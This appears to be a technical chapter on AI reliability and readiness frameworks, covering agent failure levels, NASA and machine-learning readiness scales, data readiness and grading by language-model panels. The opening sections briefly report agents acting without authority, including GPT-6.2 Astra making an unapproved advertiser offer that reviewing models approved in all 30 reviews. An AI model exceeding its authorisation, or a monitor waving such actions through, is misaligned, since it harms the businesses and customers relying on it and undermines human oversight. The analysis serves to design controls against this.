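A success rate doesn't show what to repair. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, each with its own controls. Of the examples below, the Air Canada case is real, the advertiser case comes from the office tests, and the other two are invented.

| Level | Ordinary example | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out | Check answers against the source |
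| Operational loop | A payment tool times out after paying a refund, and the agent tries again without checking, so the customer gets the money twice | Limits on retries; checks before each step; a way to undo it |
| Agent's conduct | The agent offers an advertiser a slot without the sales manager's approval | Narrow permissions; a separate program that blocks unauthorised actions |
| Network and governance | One agent summarises a complaint for another and leaves out that the customer has already had a refund | Pass on the original text; independent checks |

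Failures in an agent's operational loop are easy to confuse with failures in its conduct. The loop fails when the agent doesn't carry out its own checks or stop when it should, while conduct fails when the agent does something it had no authority to do, even if every step worked as planned. A better model might prevent the chatbot's mistake, but not necessarily the others. Adding agents can make matters worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer delegation chains completed more work but broke more authorisation rules.

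Serious incidents often involve failures at several levels. Air Canada, for example, had no step that sent policy questions put to its chatbot to an authoritative source. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful, because a programmer reads each suggestion before using it. The same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent that changes a company's database without human review. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 100 wrong, all 100 errors reach customers unless someone checks its work. A reviewer who catches 95% of them would reduce that number to five.

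The proposal is sound, but it depends on the reviewer, and a second language model may be a poor substitute for a person. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its working day well, without giving them the list of checks. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. On the two days when GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer, the models approved its work in all 30 reviews.

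Pan and colleagues recommend that a company write down its reliability case before giving an agent more freedom. Early uses should require human confirmation, and a barrier should block irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in the field. They suggest specifying the agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access like that of an untrusted computer account. Because an agent can ignore its instructions, the barrier has to be a separate mechanism that the agent can't switch off.

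For banks and other financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives a procedure for applying the measures. Testers run each task repeatedly, with more runs where mistakes would be costly. They set the minimum acceptable results beforehand and report each measure separately.

Suppose the company that owns Plants A and B wants an agent to refund customers for defective parts. A requirement with invented limits might read:

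> The agent shall handle refund requests for type K parts under revision 3 of the returns policy, and shall pass all other requests to an employee. It may pay up to €200 by itself. A separate program shall block larger payments until an employee approves them. In a test of 300 different requests, each run five times with different wording, the agent shall reach the correct result on all five runs for at least 285 requests, and shall attempt no unauthorised payment on any run. The company shall repeat the test after any change to the model, instructions, tools or policy.

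If the agent only drafted refunds for an employee to approve, the company could reasonably accept 240 requests instead of 285. The ban on unauthorised payments applies to attempts, so the agent fails even if the other program stops the payment. The five runs of a request count as a single trial, just as repeated photographs of one part do. If a test of 300 requests produced no unauthorised attempts, the company could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such requests would lead to one within five runs.

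## How does a readiness framework take a model from research to use?

The requirement for the refund agent applies to a finished system. Long before a system can pass such a test, a company has to decide whether to collect more data, hand a research model over to product engineers, or install the model. A readiness framework supports these decisions with an ordered scale of levels that show how mature and well proven a technology is.

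### NASA's nine levels

Readiness frameworks come from spaceflight, where a fault found after launch may be impossible to repair. A NASA researcher devised a seven-level scale in 1974, and NASA formally defined it in 1989, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* records that a white paper extended the scale to nine levels in 1995.

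*Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) illustrates the readiness levels with a system that steers a Mars lander by comparing camera images with a map.

| Level | What the developers have shown | The Mars landing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | 1989: a study explores precise landing on Mars |
| 2 | A concept and its use | 2004: engineers set out the concept and the performance they want |
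| 3 | Proof of concept | 2005: experiments match descent images to images from orbit |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | 2007: the software processes data recorded on a rocket flight |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | 2013: prototype hardware runs fast enough in real time |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype works on a helicopter over varied ground |
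| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | 2015: it guides a test rocket to two precise landings |
| 8 | The final system passes all its tests | 2020: the flight version passes |
| 9 | The system has worked in a real mission | 2021: it helps land a rover on Mars |

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions most likely to make the new technology fail, but not everything about the mission. NASA wants new technology to reach Level 6 before a project's preliminary design review, because later failures are much more expensive.

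Beauchamp and Frerking stress that a level always refers to stated requirements. Equipment proven in Earth orbit may not be ready for the surface of Mars. By the same reasoning, the inspection system could be at Level 9 for Plant A and at a much lower level for Plant B. They also encourage reviews by people outside the project because, they report, technologists tend to overestimate the readiness of their own work.

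The scale suits hardware better than software. NASA removed the software levels from its guide because software developers had no standard way to use them. GAO reports that experts find software-only systems hard to grade because they have no physical properties to observe. Learned software is harder still to grade because its behaviour depends on data, which NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* barely covers. Its software column mentions synthetic data at Level 2 and realistic, full-scale problems at Level 6, but not where the data came from.

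### Ten levels for machine learning

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scale to learned models. Its framework, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), grew out of a 2020 workshop paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. Lavin and colleagues consider NASA's full process excessive for most software, but they also object to the common practice of adjusting a pretrained model on a company's data and installing it straight away. MLTRL adds a Level 0 for theory and attaches data requirements to every level. For some levels, it specifies what the reviewers check but not who they are.

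| Level | Work | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Study the literature and work out the mathematics | None needed, but a plan for obtaining them | The head of the research team |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Run small experiments on particular properties of the method | A sample, real or synthetic | Fellow researchers |
| 2. Proof of principle | Test the method in simulated settings; write formal research requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether reproducible results support the research claims |
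| 3. System development | Turn research code into a sound prototype | As at Level 2, with some set aside for software tests | Applied AI specialists and engineers join |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstrate the technology in a real scenario | Real data that represent the intended use | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy; product managers become involved |
| 5. Capability | Hand the technology from researchers to a mixed product team | As at Level 4, in a form that more people can use | Whether the research requirements are met and stakeholders agree on the product's |
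| 6. Application | Write product-quality code; decide where the model will run | Data from other sources, altered inputs and adversarial examples | Code, product requirements, ethics and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connect the model to existing systems | Test sets, and rules for managing and using data | Data pipelines and tests |
| 8. Mission-ready | Test the final system under expected conditions | Automatic records of inputs and performance | Representatives of all stakeholders check every requirement and decide whether to install |
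| 9. Deployment | Monitor, maintain and update the system | Live inputs and outputs, and labels when they arrive | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

Up to Level 3, a team can work with synthetic data. For the inspection system, it could paste drawn cracks onto photographs of good parts to test cheaply whether a method is promising. At Level 4 it needs photographs of real cracks, even if a statistical test shows that the drawn ones look similar. A research team may report only a benchmark score, but at Level 4 the team also has to report computing costs and figures that matter to users, such as the number of false alarms an inspector would face.

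Lavin and colleagues want Level 5 to be hard to pass because it commits the company to building a product. Researchers have to share demonstrations and example code, so that the product doesn't depend on knowledge that only one person has.

At Level 6, the team checks robustness to differences between development and use. It tests how well the model carries over to data from other sources, changes inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and tries adversarial examples. The team should include photographs from Plant B by this level at the latest. If it waited until Level 8, it could discover the effect of yellow lamps only after other engineers had built the gate, the database and the inspectors' screens around a model that needed retraining.

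At Level 9 the team watches for faulty data, drift and changes in the correct answers, using methods like those described earlier for detecting errors in use. Labels often arrive late, so the system has to store its outputs to compare with them. Lavin and colleagues require the team to write the drift tests well before installation. At Plant A, this would let the engineers learn how much the daily count of flagged parts normally varies before they have to interpret an alarm.

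### Reviews, cards and the least ready component

Each level ends with a gated review, where reviewers either pass the technology to the next level or list the remaining tasks. They also go through an ethics checklist. After a pass, the team spends a day or two discussing what went wrong and tidying up its work. The panel changes as the project advances, so a mathematician judges the theory and someone who runs a production line later judges whether the product will be usable. However, MLTRL does not require a reviewer from outside the project, which leaves it vulnerable to the optimism that Beauchamp and Frerking describe.

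A TRL Card carries information from one review to the next. It records owners, reviewers and versions of the code, model and data, along with knowledge that otherwise tends to stay with the developers, such as assumptions and known weaknesses. A card for the invented inspection model might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Model version 2.3, at Level 6 |
| Training data | 80,000 photographs from Plant A, 1,600 of them showing defects; none from Plant B |
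| Assumptions | White lamps; 2% of parts defective |
| Known weakness | Catches 97% of defects on matt parts but only 60% on shiny ones |
| Needed for Level 7 | Results on photographs from Plant B, including some under yellow lamps |

A manager at Plant B wouldn't need to understand how the model works to see from this card that it isn't ready for that plant. But the card depends on the candour of the people who fill it in. If nobody tested shiny parts separately, the card would omit the weakness, and a reader couldn't tell that omission from a good result.

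A system's level is that of its least ready component. If the model is at Level 8, the camera software at Level 9 and the drift monitor at Level 4, the system is at Level 4. Averaging the levels would give 7 and hide that nobody has shown the monitor working at a real plant.

NASA's version of this rule is more cautious. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, a system's level can be no higher than that of its lowest component and may be lower, because components can pass their own tests and still fail together. For example, the camera software might crop each picture tightly while the model was trained on pictures with a wide margin. A new component tested in isolation can get no higher than NASA's Level 5. MLTRL's integration tests at Level 7 address mismatches between components, but a team that skipped them and took the minimum of its component levels would overrate the system.

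### Going back a level

Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move backwards as well as forwards. A switchback returns a component to an earlier level, where it must meet the requirements and pass the reviews again, so it involves more than retraining the model on additional data.

A discovery switchback follows a technical surprise. For example, a vision model at Level 6 may turn out to work only with a type of camera that the product won't have. The model then returns to Level 3, and the team has to prove the concept again with the product's cheaper camera.

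Reviewers order a review switchback, often because of money or timing. The switchback commonly returns a component from Level 6 or 7 to Level 4. The rest of the project can continue without that component.

An embedded switchback is a return to an earlier level that is planned from the start. One goes from Level 4 back to Level 2, so that researchers can improve a method while engineers keep working on the surrounding system. In a particle physics project that Lavin and colleagues describe, researchers used this switchback to develop a faster way to infer what had happened in a simulated collision.

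Under another embedded switchback, any changed component of a deployed system must return to Level 7 or earlier. Elsewhere, the paper gives the standard route as Level 9 to Level 4. The two statements are compatible, but Lavin and colleagues don't specify which changes require which level. A sensible reading is that a retrained model of the same design goes to Level 7, while a new method or a new kind of data goes to Level 4.

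The rule applies when a component changes, so it doesn't clearly cover a change in the surroundings. The company could move the inspection system to Plant B without changing any code, and the system would keep its Level 9. The regular Level 9 review might lead to a switchback, but perhaps only after months of poor results. NASA ties each level to stated requirements, which closes this gap because a new plant means new requirements and a new assessment.

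Few companies begin with theory. A team that adopts an existing object-recognition model can start at Level 3 or 4 but can't skip any later levels. It also can't properly return to a level it never worked through, so if the model has a fault from its original training, the team may lack the people and data to repair it and have to choose another model.

### Scoring the risks

For each requirement, the team calculates

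risk = probability of failure × value,

where the value is a whole number from 1 to 10 that expresses how much the component matters. Take two components of the inspection line, with invented figures. The lamp controller has a 20% chance of failing within a year and a value of 3, so its risk is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The model has a 6% chance of starting to miss a dangerous type of crack within a year and a value of 10, so its risk is also 0.06 × 10 = 0.6.

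The two failures have equal scores but very different costs. If a broken lamp stops the line for an hour and costs €2,000, the expected loss is €400 a year. If the missed cracks lead to a recall that costs €500,000, the expected loss is €30,000, or 75 times as much. A scale that ends at 10 can't represent a failure 250 times as costly as another. The score also doesn't reflect how soon anyone would notice the failure. Workers would see a dark lamp within seconds, but the plant could ship cracked parts for weeks before anyone noticed.

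The probabilities may be little better than guesses. Suppose five similar lines each ran for a year without such a model failure. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only probabilities above 45%, so the model's true score could be anywhere from 0 to 4.5. A team should therefore write down the evidence behind each probability and treat the ranking as provisional. The score is useful mainly for deciding what to test first, and a catastrophic failure needs a separate limit, however low its score.

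### Tests before installation

Most of the integration tests at Level 7 compare a model with something other than a single accuracy figure.

A fixed reference set, which Lavin and colleagues call a "golden dataset", lets a team compare successive versions of a model on the same examples. A retrained model can keep its 95% catch rate but miss different defects, so the team should compare the versions' results on each part. If the parts that only the new version misses all have the same type of crack, the team has found a fault that is not visible in the overall catch rate.

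Critical-scenario tests cover the conditions and groups with the highest risk scores. For the inspection line they might include shiny parts, yellow lamps and the two together. Metamorphic tests check known relations between the outputs for related inputs. Three relations for the inspection model could be:

- Turning the photograph upside down leaves the answer unchanged.
- Making it 5% brighter leaves the answer unchanged.
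- Drawing a crack on a photograph of a good part raises the stated probability of a defect.

The first two relations need no labels, so the team can test them on any photograph from Plant B. If the answer changes when the picture is turned, at least one of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. But a model that called every part good would satisfy both relations. It would fail the third, which is a reason to include relations in which the answer must change as well as those in which it must stay the same.

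In a data-fault test, an engineer feeds the system duplicated photographs, photographs with swapped colours or records without part numbers, and checks that it detects the faults. Lavin and colleagues warn against relying on the model's performance to reveal bad data. If the camera at Plant A produced only black pictures and the model called every part good, its accuracy would rise from 97% to 98%. A direct check for black pictures would find the fault at once.

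At Level 8, the team tests the complete system in conditions close to use. In shadow running, the model receives live inputs and the team records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Suppose inspectors at Plant B still sort every part by hand. In 24 working days, the model could judge 240,000 parts alongside them. If a quarter of all defects are severe, about 300 of those parts would have severe defects. That is just enough to support a 1% limit on the miss rate for these defects, provided the model misses none and the inspectors' labels are right.

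Shadow running can't show how people will behave once they depend on the system. An inspector who trusts the camera may look less carefully at the parts it passes. A canary test, in which the model first takes over a small share of the work, gives some evidence about this while limiting any damage. Reviewers at Level 8 often find gaps in the tests and send the component back to Level 7.

### Three projects with different data

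Lavin and colleagues describe five projects. Three of them had markedly different problems with data.

The first project began at Level 0 with a theory about the geometry in which a model represents images. *Manifolds for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection* (Naud and Lavin, 2020) used this theory to find unusual images without labelled examples of anomalies. From Level 5, the project had two applications, finding cancer in brain tissue and finding defects in metal surfaces.

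In the metal application, differences between sites changed the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added a check for this to the automatic tests that every new version had to pass, and used the route from Level 9 to Level 4 to bring field experience into further research. Reviewers of both applications also worried that users would distort the data. For example, a pathologist may submit only slides that are hard to judge by eye, so the model's live inputs drift from its training data.

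Lavin and colleagues don't state how much the metal-inspection sites differed or how much the new check helped. Naud and Lavin report results for other surfaces, using benchmark images of cracks and circuit boards. The method found 92% to 100% of the anomalies with a precision of 42% to 45%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. A version with ordinary flat geometry did about as well as the versions based on the new theory. These results show that the method could help a human inspector, but they only weakly support the idea that began the project.

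The recycling project, a phone app meant to recognise types of rubbish, had too few real images because rubbish varies enormously and some types rarely appear in photographs. The team started at Level 4 with an existing recognition model and generated artificial images with *Unity Perception* (2021), a tool its developers had tried on 63 grocery products. At Level 6 the team added controls for the lighting, camera, background and position of objects. They labelled the artificial images by the same rules as the real ones and compared the two sets with statistical tests.

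The team therefore used synthetic data again two levels after real data had become compulsory, this time to fill gaps in a collection of real data. Lavin and colleagues warn that a model trained on synthetic images and then adjusted on newer real ones can become miscalibrated in ways that are hard to notice. Faults were even harder to notice in this app because it used several models in sequence, with input from the user in between. A slight decline in the first model's performance might have no visible effect until an unusual object made the whole app fail. The team responded by adding tests at several points in the sequence.

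The meteor project, described in *AI-Enhanced Data Processing and Discovery Crowd Sourcing for Meteor Shower Mapping* (Ganju, Hatua and colleagues, 2023), had a decade of recordings but labels for only one year. A network of cameras records moving lights in the night sky, and scientists used to sort the meteors from aircraft, birds and clouds by hand. The labelled year contained 4,510 meteors and 29,600 other objects. The team trained a classifier on that year and used it to label the other years. Its confident predictions became training labels, and scientists checked the doubtful ones.

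This saves a lot of work, but a confident mistake goes into the training data unchecked. Conditions also differ by location. Sand covers camera boxes in the United Arab Emirates, and fireflies in Australia and New Zealand can look like meteors. A classifier trained without images of fireflies could label one a meteor with high confidence, so the scientists would need to check some confident answers from each new location too.

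Lavin and colleagues report that the method of labelling the old recordings raised scores slightly in Level 8 tests, but reviewers sent it back to Level 7 for the next version so that it wouldn't delay the current one. *SpaceML* (2020) had already described the meteor project as "TRL-9". A system can be at that level while a component for its next version is still at Level 7.

The published scores need the same care as the precision figures for Plants A and B. Ganju and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 98% for their best model. For their first model, at the same segment length, 81% of the validation examples were meteors, compared with 13% of the objects in the labelled year. If they tested the best model on a similar mix, it misclassified about 16% of the non-meteors as meteors, and its precision would be only about 49% if 13% of the objects were meteors. Reviewers who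 asked for results at the frequency expected in use would have found any such drop, and MLTRL gives them a reason to ask because it requires representative data at Level 4.

### How good is the evidence?

People who built the framework had ties to the projects that illustrate it. Lavin helped to invent the inspection method, two co-authors worked for Unity, whose tool the recycling team used, and Ganju helped to build the meteor system. The accounts are detailed because of these ties, but for the same reason they are poor evidence that the framework caused the successes. The projects also had no comparison groups. Lavin and colleagues write several times that a team would probably have missed a problem without MLTRL, but an ordinary, careful review might have found the same problem.

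It is also unclear whether readiness levels helped the meteor project. Its automation began in 2017, three years before the workshop paper, so the levels may have been partly applied in hindsight. Ganju and colleagues' own description of the project doesn't mention them. They credit automation with clearing a backlog of three to four months and making results available the next morning, which a team could have achieved without a formal scale.

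NASA's original scale has slightly better evidence behind it. GAO compares four products by the readiness of their technologies when development began. A military helicopter with components at Levels 3 to 5 ran 101% over its cost estimate and 120% over its schedule. An anti-tank weapon with components at Levels 2 and 3 ran 88% over cost and 62% over schedule. A satellite with a solar array at Level 6 and a car with two features at Level 8 had no overruns. Four products this different can't establish a general rule, and GAO notes that the helicopter also suffered from changes in scope and funding. The comparison covers only cost and delay, so it isn't direct evidence about failures in use.

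Some outsiders have adopted MLTRL, which shows that people who didn't design the scale find it usable. Mayo Clinic Laboratories, for example, uses it in a teaching exercise in which readers have to place a hospital's model at Level 4. A study of its benefits would have to compare the number of failures after installation in similar projects with and without it.

A more practical weakness is that the levels set no numerical thresholds. A team whose model lost more than 20 points of accuracy at a new hospital, as the tissue-image model in the WILDS tests did, could record the loss on the card and still pass the Level 6 review if its own requirements allowed it. Two companies could also both claim Level 8 for models with very different miss rates. The omission is understandable because the framework is meant for work on meteors as well as medicine, but a buyer who is told a level should ask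 for the requirements and test results behind it.

Lavin and colleagues compare MLTRL to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", and say that it can't fix biased data or make up for data that a team can't obtain. For a simple application, the full process may be more than a team needs. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a general, well-founded way to calculate how errors and uncertainties spread through a complex system of software, hardware, data and people. Until someone does, a team can't work out a system's failure rate from the readiness levels of its components, and has to measure it on the complete system.

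## Can one readiness scale cover different data and domains?

A readiness level sums up evidence from particular data, a particular site and a particular task, but the number doesn't show which ones. A manager at Plant B who hears only that the inspection system is at Level 9 can't tell that all the evidence came from Plant A. Yet organisations use levels for decisions like whether to move the system to Plant B, which would be a new application. According to GAO's *Appendix VIII*, experts agree that levels are the most common measure for communicating readiness, including that of existing technology in a new application.

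### Readiness against generality

One answer is to fix the scope of the claim before grading it. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, keep the nine levels of NASA's scale but plot them against generality, the range of tasks and conditions that a technology can handle. They build each chart as follows:

1. Divide the technology into versions of growing scope, each of which can do everything the previous one could.
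2. Find the highest readiness level that any research team or company has reached with each version.
3. Have specialists check the grades, and draw error bars where the right level is in doubt.

The curve usually falls as scope grows. Robots that vacuum floors are at Level 9, for example, but Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) put cleaning robots that handle objects, such as laundry, at Level 3 in the second edition of the report, *AI Watch*. A steep fall suggests the broader version of the technology needs basic research. A flat curve at a middle level may mean the remaining obstacles are safety or ease of use.

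The second edition also grades robots that carry goods inside factories. They reach Level 9 in a separate space with markers to steer by, Levels 7 to 9 in general factories where people may be present, and Levels 5 to 8 when they also have to pick up and handle the goods. A buyer who knew only about the Level 9 rating could order one for a busy, unmodified factory and receive technology that is only at Level 7 there.

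These charts describe the state of a technology, so they are less useful for judging a product. Each grade describes the best system anywhere, on the grounds that others quickly copy digital advances, but a particular supplier may be far behind. Plants also can't be ranked by scope. Plant B has yellow lamps and another plant might have a different camera, and neither set of conditions includes the other. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that some technologies don't fit a single order. Their grades also go out of date quickly. In 2020 they put systems with broad knowledge and common sense at Level 1, a grade that general-purpose language models have since made obsolete.

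### Minimum gates in defence

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) adds conditions to the scale instead of a second axis. A system has to meet minimum standards in five areas, however mature its technology. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines the areas for military systems. The last column applies these areas to the hypothetical move to Plant B.

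| Gate | What an evaluator checks | At Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Behaviour stays within commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement | The system must reject what this plant's customer counts as a defect |
| Justified confidence | Test results, including results under stress, justify trusting the system | No tests yet |
| Governance | Someone is accountable, controls versions, monitors the system and can shut it down | The procedures from Plant A need an owner here |
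| Data readiness | Training and test data represent the conditions of use | No labelled photographs |
| Human readiness | Operators know the system's limits and have procedures for using it | Inspectors have never worked with it |

Data readiness depends on the mission. A drone whose vision model learned only from summer images has low data readiness for winter operations, even if it flies well in summer. Human readiness already has a separate scale. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) describes it as an addition to technology readiness levels and reports that the US Department of Defense is adopting the standard behind it.

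The gates can change a grade drastically. *RAIL*, a paper on automatic grading (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), reports that in the original case studies a commercially mature system at Level 9 could score as low as Level 1 once the evaluators considered risks specific to AI. However, the abstract of the original paper describes the graded systems as hypothetical, so the case illustrates how strict the rules are but is not evidence that a real Level 9 product was unsafe.

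Browne and Bailey don't give numerical minimums for the gates, and they admit that alignment is partly a judgement. They want an independent team to do the grading, to counter developers' optimism. In an emergency, commanders could still use a system that only partly met one criterion, provided they knew about the shortfall and had a plan to limit the damage.

### Grading the data separately

Data can be ready for one purpose and useless for another, so some researchers grade data separately from the model. Lawrence's *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) uses three bands. Band C concerns access, and its lowest grades include what *Data Science and Digital Systems* (2019) calls "hearsay data", which people believe exists but nobody has loaded into a computer. In Band B, which concerns validity, a team removes duplicates, identifies noise and describes what is missing (*We Need to Talk About Data*,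 2021). Band A concerns whether the data suit a defined task, and A1 is the highest grade.

No data set can enter Band A until someone has named the task. In Lawrence's example, customer records are A1 for predicting who will leave a company but only B1 for predicting who will respond to a special offer. Similarly, the photographs from Plant A could be A1 for Plant A and B1 for Plant B. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) notes that a data set may also fall back to Band C if analysis uncovers a privacy problem. It also mentions a variant with five bands, from C up to AAA, so an "A" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

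*Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single grade with a table of five readiness levels, from raw to fully AI-ready, and five processing stages, from loading the data to splitting them into files for training on a supercomputer. The table helps engineers find which stage is delaying a project. But Plant A's photographs could be fully AI-ready in this sense, with every step automated, and still include no yellow light.

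The newest of these frameworks, *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues, 2026), has no levels. It lists 25 criteria for the preparation, quality, documentation and accessibility of data, and for the targets (the answers a model learns to predict). Scientists then rated how much each criterion mattered in their own projects, from essential to irrelevant. They rated most of the quality criteria essential for a weather-forecasting model, which needs complete grids of clean data. They rated several irrelevant for a model that detects faulty sensor readings, because it has to learn from the faults that cleaning would remove.

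Weigel and colleagues therefore argue against adding the ratings into one score, and they hold that no data set can be completely ready for every use. The ratings are also somewhat subjective, since groundwater researchers valued documentation more in their second study than in their first. The evidence behind the list is thin. The survey that helped start the work had ten usable responses, and Weigel and colleagues state that their example projects don't amount to external validation.

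### One grade from a panel of language models

Vasquez and colleagues do the opposite and merge three frameworks into one nine-level scale. The three are the European readiness charts, MLTRL and a 2019 model that grades several aspects of a project separately. They call the scale AIRL, an abbreviation Browne and colleagues had already used for the defence framework, so "AIRL 4" can refer to a level in either one.

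The grade starts from the most realistic setting in which the system has worked. Tests on public benchmarks earn Level 3, tests on real data that represent the intended use earn Level 5, a pilot on site earns Level 7, and sustained operation with monitoring earns Level 9. Weaknesses can then lower it:

grade = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ).

Here ℓ is the level for the setting. The six caps c₁ to c₆ cover the specification, the existence, quality and legality of the data, expert knowledge, and the algorithm. Each cap is 9 if there is no stated gap, and otherwise 6 or 4, depending on the gap's severity. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. If a model has completed a pilot (ℓ = 7) but the legality of its data is unclear (c = 4), its grade is 4.

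RAIL assigns this grade from a written description. One language model picks the setting, and six others each look for gaps in a single area and must quote the passage that reveals each gap. Code then takes the minimum. A final language model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the method by grading ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institute in four ways, all with the language model Qwen3-32B.

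| Method | Average grade | Range |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| European version for AI, single prompt | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Merged scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Merged scale, panel (RAIL) | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

The European version put six of the ten theses at Level 7, which means a prototype working in its real environment and is implausible for student research. One thesis received a 7 for reconstructing a single object with a real camera. On the merged scale, the panel and the single prompt gave eight theses the same level. The panel gave the other two a 4, while the single prompt gave them a 5. In one of those two, on detecting tomatoes, the data-quality model identified a sentence, missed by the single prompt, stating that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for a single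 prompt.

The test can't show whether the grades are right, because no experts graded the theses. Agreement is also easy to reach when the grades hardly vary. RAIL gave six theses a 5, so a program that always printed "5" would have matched those six grades and been within one level on nine. RAIL's average is close to that of NASA's scale, but the two gave the same grade to only five theses. The final reviewer never changed a grade in the audited cases, so the reviewer's value remains untested.

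More seriously, RAIL doesn't account for what a description leaves out. A cap requires a stated gap, which stops the language models from inventing faults but also penalises candour. The tomato thesis would have kept its 5 instead of losing a level if its author hadn't admitted the imbalance. A company that graded its suppliers this way would need to ask a fixed list of questions and count a blank answer as a gap.

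### How often do graders agree?

Vasquez and colleagues also describe an earlier study that did have expert grades. Its researchers adapted two language models with about 2,500 examples to build an assistant that estimates readiness on the traditional scale through conversation. On eight real prototypes, the assistant matched the experts exactly on four and was one level off on three, leaving one with a larger error. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of exact agreement runs from about 16% to 84%.

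An error of one level can matter a great deal, because the step from 7 to 8 on the merged scale separates a pilot from a system that its developers have verified against every requirement. But a match on half the cases is hard to judge without knowing how often two human experts would agree. Vasquez and colleagues describe human grading as prone to inconsistency but give no rate. The error bars in the European charts show how uncertain a grade can be. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give a range from Level 5 to Level 9 for expert systems that work with changing and uncertain knowledge, partly because it was unclear how much these systems did without human maintenance.

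### Two claims about one system

Suppose the inspection system has sorted parts at Plant A for a year, with monitoring and a weekly labelled sample, but nobody has tested it anywhere else. The table shows grades for two claims its maker might advertise.

| Rules | "Works at Plant A" | "Works at any plant" |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness against generality, applied to this system alone | 9 | About 4 |
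| Defence gates | Passes if it meets the minimums set for Plant A | Fails on data readiness and justified confidence |
| Data bands | A1 | B1 at best |
| Merged scale | 9, but possibly 4 | 4 |

On the merged scale, a grader assesses each claim at its stated scope. Photographs from one plant don't represent all plants, so the broad claim doesn't reach Level 5. The camera, model and gate work together in a controlled setting, which is enough for Level 4.

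The narrow claim deserves its 9, but RAIL might grade it lower. An accurate description would mention that only 2% of the training photographs show defects. The data-quality model could classify this as the same flaw as in the tomato thesis and cap the grade at 4, even though 2% is the actual defect rate at Plant A. A system that has worked well for a year would then get the same grade as an untested claim about every factory in the world.

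### A profile for Plant B

The company needs to know about neither of those claims, but about Plant B. A readiness profile keeps the relevant facts apart instead of merging them into a number. This one uses invented figures:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model version 2.3 sorts type K parts at Plant B, under white and yellow lamps |
| Expected shifts | Defects fall from 2% to 0.5% of parts; shiny parts rise from 1% to 10%; 40% of photographs have yellow light |
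| Data available | 80,000 labelled photographs from Plant A, 1,600 of them with defects, but only about 16 with defects on shiny parts; 60,000 unlabelled photographs from Plant B |
| Label quality | Plant A: two inspectors per part, and no errors in a laboratory check of 6,300 parts. Plant B: no labels |
| Tolerated misses | 7% of defects on matt parts and 15% on shiny ones, under either lamp |
| Missing evidence | Any result from Plant B; any result under yellow lamps; a reliable catch rate for shiny parts; trained inspectors |
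| Decision | Inspectors keep sorting every part while the model runs alongside them |

Matt and shiny parts have separate limits because a single overall limit could hide the model's 40% miss rate on shiny defects.

The profile also helps the company plan its next test. A test of 30 shiny defects with at most one miss is just enough to support the 15% limit with 95% confidence. Plant B produces about three shiny defects a day under white lamps and two under yellow ones, so collecting 30 under each takes about 15 days if inspectors label every part.

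Those 15 days would raise the system to Level 7 on the merged scale, which counts a trial alongside human workers as a pilot. The scale's designers based the level on where a system ran rather than on its measured performance, because a grader can identify the setting from almost any description. A model that missed 40% of shiny defects could therefore still reach Level 7, unless one of the panel's models capped the level based on the description. The profile would show the 40% next to the 15% limit.

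### A level or a profile?

A single level is much easier to communicate than a profile, and someone who oversees many projects can hardly read a profile for each. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* summarises a European Commission study of the EU's research programme, where most projects start at Levels 1 to 3 and almost half reach Levels 6 to 8 by the end. Nobody could produce that count from thousands of separate profiles. A single level also allows clear rules, such as one that no system below Level 8 may control a production line.

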